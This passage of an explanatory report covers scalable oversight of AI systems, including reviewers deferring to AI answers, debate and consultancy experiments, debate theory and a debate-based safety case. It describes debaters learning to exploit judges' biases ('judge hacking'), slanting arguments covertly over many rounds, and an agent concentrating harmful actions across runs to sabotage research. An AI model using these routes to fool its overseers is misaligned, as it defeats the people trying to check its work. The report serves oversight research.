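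### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman's participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which would be encouraging if it explained their success. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) checked this against the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. In 399 attempts at exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and those who sent none did best.

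People may therefore have used a simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. The transcripts do not prove this, since a hard question could by itself cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. But the same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. It did not appear with the questions about stories, where the strategy would have been useless because nobody had time to read the story.

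A person can score well by answering the questions she knows and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. She will score 82%, which is 40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%. That is 12 points higher than the model's score, even though she caught none of its errors on the questions she could not answer herself. Once the model correctly answers every question she can answer, her score will be the same as the model's.

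### How research made people surer of wrong answers

In a pilot experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four difficult questions each and let them chat with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who used it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read a short argument for each of the two possible answers.

The researchers suspected that these participants had too little time and commitment, so they designed a more demanding experiment. They recruited 106 British freelancers who had completed a trial version of the task. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into or from Lojban, an artificial language.

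For each question, participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer written by GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six research guidelines, in which GPT-4 suggested what to look into when checking its answer. Participants then revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, and gave a final estimate.

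GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly (75%). Participants with the guidelines scored 73% and those without them scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The guidelines seemed to lower scores slightly among the first 67 people to finish, but not among the remaining 39.

Each person spent about 16 hours on research and still did no better than the deference baseline. Since the group without guidelines scored 74%, its members must have wrongly rejected slightly more answers than they corrected.

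After the research, participants were also more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. When they found nothing against the answer, many took that as evidence for it. One participant who could not follow a legal question wrote that she "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

An ideal reasoner would also become more confident after a search that found nothing, but only a little if the search was weak. Suppose she starts 75% confident, and her research exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. After an empty search, she should be about 79% confident. But when the research exposes a wrong answer, her confidence in it drops to zero, so her average confidence across all wrong answers falls from 75% to about 63%. A rise in average confidence in wrong answers is therefore a sign of biased reasoning, unless the evidence on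 those questions happened to be misleading.

The guidelines were also not very good. Experts who reviewed them for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a lay person towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. The participants would have needed expert knowledge to tell which suggestions to follow.

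Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple kinds of help, and that their results are weak evidence about stronger kinds, such as debate over several rounds. The experiment also used only twelve wrong answers, a small sample of the ways an AI system can go wrong. But it realistically models a common arrangement, in which an organisation gives a conscientious employee a search engine and twenty minutes to check an AI's answer.

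### Debate when judges already have a view

Debate over several rounds has done better, even with judges who hold strong opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half sceptical of it. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. They judged each claim before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cited sources. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions.

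| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15 points among those with mainstream views, but less than 5 points among the sceptics, where it could be due to chance. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage of 4 to 10% for debate.

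Debate also gave judges a better sense of when they were right than consultancy did. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). A judge who always gave a confidence of 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

The results of consultancy depend heavily on how often the consultant is right, which the researchers set at about half. In their sessions, judges rejected the consultant's position about 37% of the time when it was wrong and 16% of the time when it was right. If judges had behaved the same way with a consultant who was right 70% of the time, they would have been as accurate as the judges of debates. With a consultant who was right 75% of the time, they would have reached about 72%, while people who always accepted its answer would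 have reached 75%. The experiment therefore shows that debate is better than listening to an adviser who is wrong half the time, but not that it is better than trusting a good adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but weaker result from a larger experiment. The 507 participants answered questions about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. About half of the participants in each condition began with a false belief about the general topic. In the debate condition, each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

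The 16-point gain is encouraging, but the final figure of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Only about 90 people judged these debates, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 47% to 67%. Debate seems to have made misinformed people about as accurate as people with no opinion would have been, and perhaps slightly more accurate.

Confidence ratings were more useful here than in the Wharton study of puzzle-solvers, where people were just as confident when the chatbot misled them. In a larger set of judgments made after debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the others to a specialist if its own tests show the same pattern.

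Using a weaker AI model to judge the debates would be cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found that debates did not consistently help such judges. When the models were given no instructions about what to believe, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Debate also becomes less reliable as the overseen system grows stronger relative to its overseer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but the rate fell in every game as this gap widened.

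### The agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that earlier experiments compared debate with the wrong baseline, partly because of this dependence on the consultant's accuracy. Debate lets the judge hear both sides, so it is bound to look good against a baseline in which, half the time, the judge hears only the wrong side.

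They also object to measuring oversight by the judge's accuracy. If the AI system could pick any answer and the judge always believed it, she would be very accurate, perhaps more so than after a debate, because current models usually pick the right answer. But there would be no oversight, and a system that began to lie would face no penalty.

Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. A researcher runs the protocol twice on the same question, once with the system defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. Each time, the judge states how probable she finds the answer that the system defends. The difference is

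log(*p* for the true answer) − log(*p* for the false answer)

where each *p* comes from the run in which the system defended that answer. If the judge gives a truthful system a probability of 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. A positive number means that honesty pays, and zero means that the system gains equally from truth and lies. The judge who believes everything scores log(1) − log(1) = 0.

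The agent score difference does not depend on how often the system is honest. The judge who gives the two systems 0.8 and 0.6, for example, gives the right answer a probability of 80% if the system is always truthful. If it lies half the time, her average falls to 60%, because she gives the truth only 40% whenever the system lies. Her gullibility is the same in both cases, and so is the agent score difference, at 0.29.

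For a reviewer who only accepts or rejects answers, a designer can calculate a similar figure from the reviewer's detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*. The reviewer accepts a share 1 − *f* of sound answers and 1 − *d* of faulty ones, so the difference is log[(1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*)]. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges accepted 84% of the consultant's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, which again gives 0.29. In debate, the side with the true answer won 70% of the time and the other side 30%, which gives 0.85. The judges' opinions before they heard from any AI give about 0.5. On this rough calculation, debate rewarded honesty more than the judges' unaided opinions would have, and consultancy rewarded it less.

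Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same order in a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and an AI judge. They used a version of the measure based on squared errors instead of logarithms. Debate scored about 1.4, a judge without help 1.2, and consultancy about 0.3. A judge that read one argument and could not ask questions also scored 1.2, so the conversation seems to have made the judge easier to fool. People may differ, since they could be better or worse than a small language model at questioning a liar.

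The measure is limited because the systems in such tests lie on researchers' instructions, and a system with its own reasons to deceive might lie differently. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying works very well.

An organisation that trains an AI system on reviewers' verdicts should care most about the agent score difference, because it determines what the training rewards. One that only wants to know whether to rely on an answer should compare its reviewers with the deference baseline. Debate can produce a favourable agent score difference even when reviewers do no better than that baseline.

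### Dividing the work between human and AI raters

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to beat that baseline by letting people decide only some of the cases. Their raters checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI system with a search engine rated 87.7% of the same sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people.

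The AI system rated every sentence 50 times, and its confidence was measured as the share of ratings that agreed. Confidence was 62% or lower for 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine ways of helping the human raters with the difficult sentences. Only showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64% with the evidence and 62% without it. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A single-round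 debate made no difference either way, perhaps because raters ignored it.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with evidence alone and again took majority verdicts, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This is one of the few cases where people and AI together clearly beat an AI that was better than the people alone.

The gain may be smaller than it appears. Even if none of the nine kinds of help worked, there would be a nearly one in five chance of at least one result as strong as that for evidence alone. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences, and some of the people in the repeat had taken part before. In a later round, the raters had become much better at the task, and evidence no longer helped them. Without help, they brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made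 them worse.

A follow-up with more varied material was less successful. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 questions, which covered facts, reasoning, bias, deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The groups and the model often made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

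The researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, a form of decomposition, Google's Gemini split the task into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, without help | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, with help |
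|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Decomposition | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With help, people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors but agreed with it more often when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. On detailed plans in which an agent would do something unsafe, accuracy fell from 90% without help to 81% with candidate answers and 85% with decomposition. The groups may also have differed in other ways because of how the researchers assigned people to conditions, but the same pattern appeared with both kinds of help.

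The decomposition did not work as intended. On the cultural knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left the person nothing to answer in 86.5% of the sessions, so people were mostly reviewing the AI's answers in smaller pieces. The candidate answers did not work as intended either. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong and one of the alternatives was right, raters seldom chose the right one, even though they could not see which answer the AI preferred. On questions about deception, they chose it only 11% of the time.

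Dividing the work between people and the AI by confidence did not reliably help either. Across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and kinds of help, the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points lower than the people or the AI alone, whichever scored higher. Dividing the work this way succeeded at Google DeepMind because the AI's confidence predicted its errors well.

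### Choosing the help and testing it

Together, these experiments favour giving the reviewer something she can check over giving her another conclusion. In the DeepMind study, quotations did less harm than verdicts. For material the reviewer cannot check herself, experiments with human judges support debate more strongly than consultancy.

| Help | When it suits | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
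| Critique | The reviewer can confirm a fault once she knows where to look, for example by running the program | She accepts invented faults, or passes everything the critic passes |
| Decomposition | She can settle most of the parts from records or by calculation | The AI fills in most of the parts and she changes few of them |
| Consultancy | She can check the sources herself, and mistakes are cheap | She follows wrong advice almost as often as right advice |
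| Debate | There are two clear answers, and evidence that both sides can quote | Her verdicts are no better than before she heard the debate |
| Evidence without a verdict | Written sources can settle the question | Practised reviewers do equally well without it |

With any kind of help, the most important warning sign is that reviewers are no more accurate than they would be if they accepted every AI answer. The designer should also compare how many wrong AI answers reviewers correct with and without the help, since overall accuracy can rise even when reviewers correct fewer of them.

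People can beat the baseline by answering what they already know, so beating it is not enough either. To detect this, the designer can ask each reviewer for an answer and a confidence rating before she sees anything from the AI. Suppose she is unsure about 120 of 200 questions, and the AI is right on 84 of those. If she also gets about 84 right with the help, the help has added nothing to what she would have achieved by deferring to the AI. Chance can move a score on 120 questions by about 8 percentage points either way, so the designer will need several hundred questions that reviewers are unsure about to detect a modest improvement.

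A reviewer who scores below the baseline may still be worth having if missed errors do enough harm. With a consultant who was right 75% of the time, judges like those in the COVID-19 experiment would correct about 9 wrong answers and reject about 12 right ones for every 100 answers they reviewed. Their review would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If a reviewer corrects almost nothing on the questions she is unsure about, the organisation needs specialists for those questions or should stop using the AI for them.

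## Making debate tolerate the judge's errors

In the experiment on COVID-19 claims, judges were still wrong about 30% of the time after a debate. If a company trains AI systems on such verdicts, it rewards a debater for every mistake the judge makes in its favour, so the debaters may learn where judges go wrong. Carro and colleagues call this exploitation of judges' biases "judge hacking". Theorists have been trying since 2018 to design debates that reach the right answer anyway, but they have made more progress in handling the debaters' limits than the judge's.

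### What the theory of 2018 proves

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replaced the human judge with a fast computer program, *H*, and asked how hard a question it could settle with help. Alone, *H* can settle only the questions it can compute, a class called P. If an AI system may show it a piece of evidence, *H* can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. In a debate with two statements, Alice makes statement *x* in support of her claim about question *q*, and Bob replies with *y*. If both play perfectly, Alice wins when

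there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes.

Each further pair of statements adds another "there is" and another "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that if debates can be longer for longer questions, perfect play leads to the correct answer to every question in PSPACE. This very large class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

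One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 169. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split it again. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

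The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when the judges are human. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should also make learning central, because what trained systems learn to do may differ from what perfect players could prove.

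One mistaken belief can make the wrong side win the prime-counting debate. Many people think 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. If the judge is one of them, Alice can claim 169 primes, put the extra one at 91 and win, even if the judge is right about every other number below 1,000. Bob could prevent this by showing the judge the multiplication, but many mistaken beliefs can't be refuted so briefly.

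### A procedure that consults people

Geoffrey Irving returned to the problem at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes a procedure *M* that consults a human *H*. *M* repeatedly splits a question into smaller ones until each is simple enough for a person, has people answer every one, and combines their answers into a result, *M*(*H*). Because people can answer the same question differently, Irving represents *H*'s answer to each question as a probability distribution over possible answers.

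*M* is too large to run in full, so debate follows only one branch of the tree. If debate works perfectly, it gives the same result as *M*(*H*), including any mistakes. The debate is therefore safe only if *M*(*H*) is safe with the errors that actual people make. Showing that *M* would be safe with an ideal reasoner is not enough.

Errors accumulate here as they do in decomposition, so even rare ones matter. If an argument needs 100 human answers and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To get all 100 right 95% of the time, people could make only about one mistake in 2,000 answers.

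Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer would reduce the 63% to about 3% if their errors are independent. If people share a misconception about a question, *M* would have to reach its conclusion through other questions that they answer correctly.

### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a share *ε* of questions, but does not expect designers to know which ones. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may then choose any set of questions up to that share and replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes.

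This protects the judge from false claims, because Bob can restore the right answer wherever a human mistake would have helped Alice. He can also abuse the rule by replacing right answers with wrong ones, so Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make. Irving gives this result for debaters with unlimited computing power and is unsure how much of it holds for realistic ones.

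For example, suppose Alice claims that most of the 1,000 patients in a trial improved, and people judge from each patient's record whether that patient did. The trial's records are among 10,000 that people might be asked to judge, and *ε* is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. If 700 answers support Alice, he can reduce them to 600, and she still wins. If only 560 support her, he can reduce them to 460, and she loses although she is right. An argument that needs 100 particular answers to be "yes" fails if he changes any one of them.

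People's own mistakes can also count against a true claim. If 700 patients improved but people wrongly said "no" about 100 of them, Alice starts with 600 "yes" answers, and Bob can reduce this to 500, one short of a majority. In the worst case, a true claim must keep its majority despite errors on twice the share *ε*.

### Which questions reach the judge

The main difficulty is deciding which set of questions to use when measuring the judge's error rate, *ε*. A human judge may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters trained to win have an incentive to find that 1%. Suppose 1,000 debates each end with one question to the judge. If those questions are ordinary, she will answer about 10 incorrectly. If the debaters choose half of them from the 1% she gets wrong, she will answer about 500 incorrectly.

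If the designer measures Bob's 1% allowance against the questions that debates produce, Bob can correct only about 10 of the 500 errors. He would need an allowance of 50% to correct them all, and hardly any true claim could survive that. If the designer measures it against ordinary questions, Bob can correct all 500, because they make up no more than 1% of ordinary questions. But it is hard to say what an ordinary question would be in a debate about, for instance, an AI-written research plan. Irving notes that designers can always learn which questions debates produce by watching the trained debaters, but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. Under either measure, the limit on human error remains an assumption.

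A designer can at least test judges on the questions that trained debaters put to them. The designer needs to repeat the test as training continues, because the debaters may discover new weaknesses in the judges.

Bob also cannot write down his selection, because it covers far too many possible questions. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether he would reject the human answer to a given question. Cliff returns to his frozen state after each reply, so his replies cannot depend on earlier ones. To check that Cliff stays within the allowance, the designer asks him about a random sample of ordinary questions. This takes little human effort because no person has to answer them. Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

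The weakness of this variant is that Cliff has to work out which answers to reject before the debate has narrowed to the ones that matter. Irving considered building up Cliff's selection as the debate proceeds. But different branches of an argument can depend on the same human answers, and he did not know how to divide the allowance among the branches.

### Objections to the error limit

Wei Dai asked in the comments how to measure *ε* when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving offered two methods. An organisation can sometimes get more accurate answers by giving a team of experts more time, and can compare ordinary answers with those, provided it knows which distribution of questions to test. If it can't do this, it can raise *ε* until the AI system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that the second method "isn't amazing", since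 it finds the largest error rate the organisation can allow for while still making progress, and people may make more errors than that.

Dai also asked which claims have arguments robust enough to win. The answers relevant to any one claim may be a tiny share of all answers, so Bob could overwrite them all. In the trial example, 1% of 10,000 records was 100. If people might be asked about a million records, 1% would be 10,000, and Bob could overwrite the answers for all 1,000 patients. Alice could then win only with an argument that did not need those answers. This seems to be the real drawback of protecting against errors in unknown places, and Irving's reply did not address it.

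Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being flattered. Tiredness causes mostly random errors, but manipulation can push all the errors in one direction. A designer who knew more about when people make mistakes could give Bob a smaller allowance and restrict it to the questions where errors are likely.

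### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can also fail with a perfect judge. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument that both sides know is flawed, but neither can find the flaw.

In her example, which also uses prime numbers, Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which. If just one range contains a factor, he has a one-in-ten chance of picking it, and after six such rounds his chance of having guessed right every time is one in a million.

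The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption and presents debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

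### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob express uncertainty, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a person judges what remains.

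If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one and earn little, because her reward depends on the size of his error, which is only 10 percentage points. In each round, she also earns a reward for showing that his new estimates are inconsistent with his last one. The possible rewards grow each round, so if Bob lies for a while, an honest Alice can recover her losses once he is caught.

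The result guarantees that if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can expect a certain minimum reward whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward roughly proportional to how often her answers are right. To use it, Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows as 2^(3*q*) in the proof, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

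An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. More exactly, it is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *p*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *p*. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. The table compares this with more fragile arguments.

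| Argument | *ρ* | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each answer is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the studies agree, and a majority is enough | 4 | 4% |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 50 | 50% |
| All of 100 answers have to be right | 100 | 100% |

These limits hold even if the errors tend to occur together, as they would if one tired person judged all the studies, but not if the errors are systematic. If people always misjudge a certain kind of study, the chance of error on those studies is 100%, even though the average over all studies is 1%. The proof treats the human answer in the last round as correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

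An unstable argument loses even if it is correct. This makes the protocol safer but less useful, since there may be true claims that nobody can support with a stable argument. Mathematical proofs, for instance, usually fail if one step is wrong, so the researchers suggest having software check them. The guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so a dishonest debater may still win on some. The first version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three of the authors later found the error and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026.

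### Results from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three authors and Brown-Cohen, removes the restriction to averages. In its protocol, Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob can either object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim to pursue. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support her, at least a quarter of the studies she cites must not support her, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by picking one at random, even if he doesn't know where the lie is. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other does.

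Suppose each claim rests on 99 subclaims, over three levels. A full check would need 99³ human answers, or nearly a million. With *ρ* = 4, Bob catches a lie in at least 1 in 64 (4³) debates, so about 190 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability.

That calculation assumes the judge makes no mistakes. If she wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims at random, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. Rejecting a claim after a single loss would then mean rejecting most true claims. The organisation could have several people recheck each loss, but this would not help with claims that people systematically misjudge.

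Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers without any information about how they reach them. This result supports Dearnaley's call for a better theory of human error, though other kinds of structure in people's answers might help too.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. Their method uses only one system, which proves its result to a checker who spot-checks a few of the human answers the system used. This works if changing a small share of those answers would not change the result. For example, if a result can tolerate errors in 1% of answers, a system must falsify more than 1% to fake it, and 300 random spot checks will find a false answer with 95% probability. Chen and colleagues think such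 robustness is natural to demand, because a result that depends on every human answer being right means little. They suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but this deals only with random errors.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* comes closest to accounting for the judge's mistakes. A person puts a series of checks to a single AI system, accepts its claim after enough passes, and rejects it after one failure. Suppose a properly done check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person does each check properly at least 95% of the time. A false claim then has at most a 52.5% chance of passing one check (1 − 0.95 × 0.5).

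| Number of checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 60% |

With more checks, the person rejects more false claims but is also more likely to reject a true one by mistake. The 95% must hold whatever the AI system has said beforehand. If the system can steer the conversation towards checks that she always gets wrong, the guarantee fails, just as debate does when the debaters find her weak spots. The researchers tested the idea only with one AI model checking another, so nobody yet knows what figure would be realistic for people.

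A correct verdict may not be enough either. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater can usually win in several ways and can choose the one that also serves another purpose. In a debate about whether a piece of software is secure, for example, a debater could keep choosing true facts that make a rival product look bad. The researchers show mathematically that a debater can slant each round too little to affect the verdict and still convey a lot over many rounds.

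### Human error in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre, which the company resets after each run.

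The argument has four steps: training has taught the agent to debate well, good debaters give mostly correct answers, continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use, and the few remaining errors cannot cause a disaster.

The judge's errors threaten the second step. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they only require a limit on systematic ones. People cannot judge every debate, so an AI model has to imitate them for the rest. The limit must therefore cover systematic errors both in people's answers and in the model's imitation of them.

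Buhl and colleagues propose testing human judges with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. But people who do well in these tests may still be poor judges of research plans. In subjects without known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones, and nobody knows how low the systematic error has to be. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, much as Bob can overwrite answers in Irving's proposal.

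The fourth step limits the damage from errors that get through. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are harmful on average, and sabotage needs at least ten harmful actions in one run. If harmful actions occur independently, the chance of sabotage in a given run is about one in ten million. If the agent can instead concentrate them in some runs, the same average allows sabotage in up to one run in ten. Buhl and colleagues therefore need to rule out coordination between runs, which is one purpose of the resets.

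They say the argument is not strong with current techniques and expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to this kind of safety case more generally. Engineers in industries with long experience of safety cases use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life, and the critics find too little of this in AI alignment work.

### A proposal to model judges' biases

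An untested proposal, written in response to the safety case, would use signal detection theory to measure where judges go wrong. Psychologists use this theory to separate people's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say "yes". The judge would rate every subclaim in a debate, and researchers would calculate

*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A *d*′ of zero means that she cannot tell true claims from false ones. The judges' rates for consultancy in the COVID-19 experiment, 37% and 16%, give about 0.7. For a type of claim that people systematically get backwards, *d*′ would be negative, even if their average over all claims looked respectable.

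Under the proposal, researchers would also train one debater on data from psychological experiments so that it learns to exploit biases, and train a third AI system on the same data to flag claims that are likely to mislead. The judge would see flagged claims with a warning or not at all. Nobody has shown that a system trained this way can recognise manipulation in a free-flowing debate. If it flags too much, it could hide sound arguments from the judge. Researchers can calculate *d*′ only for claims they already know to be true or false.

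## Combining the judgments of several reviewers

Debate protocols and ordinary review desks often put the same question to several people, so that the others can outvote one person's mistake. This works only to the extent that the reviewers make different mistakes.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the favourable case in 1785. Suppose three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. A majority of five is right 84% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. For an odd number of reviewers *n*, each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

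Σ [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every *k* larger than *n*/2. If *p* is above one half, the result rises towards 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards zero. When each reviewer is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

An overseer who judges most outputs correctly can easily misjudge most of the faulty ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted a chatbot rejected only 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. A majority of three such people, judging independently, would reject about 10% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. With such reviewers, a designer who wants to catch faults should let a single objection stop the output. At least one of the three would object to about 49% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

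### Why independent reviewers make the same mistakes

Condorcet's theorem also requires the reviewers' votes to be independent, a condition that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because their votes have common causes, such as the same misleading evidence, training or noisy room (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

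Reviewers' errors may be independent within each kind of case, so the theorem could be applied to each kind separately. But reviewers will probably be wrong more often than right about some kinds. The table compares two groups in which each reviewer is right 70% of the time overall. In one group, reviewers are equally accurate on all cases. In the other, each is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of cases and 30% of the time on the rest.

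| Reviewers | One | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right on every case | 70% | 78% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 80% right on most cases, 30% on the rest | 70% | 76% | 79% | 80% |

The second group's accuracy never gets much above 80%, because once the group is large, its majority is wrong about nearly every misleading case. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few extra reviewers.

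### How many objections should stop an output

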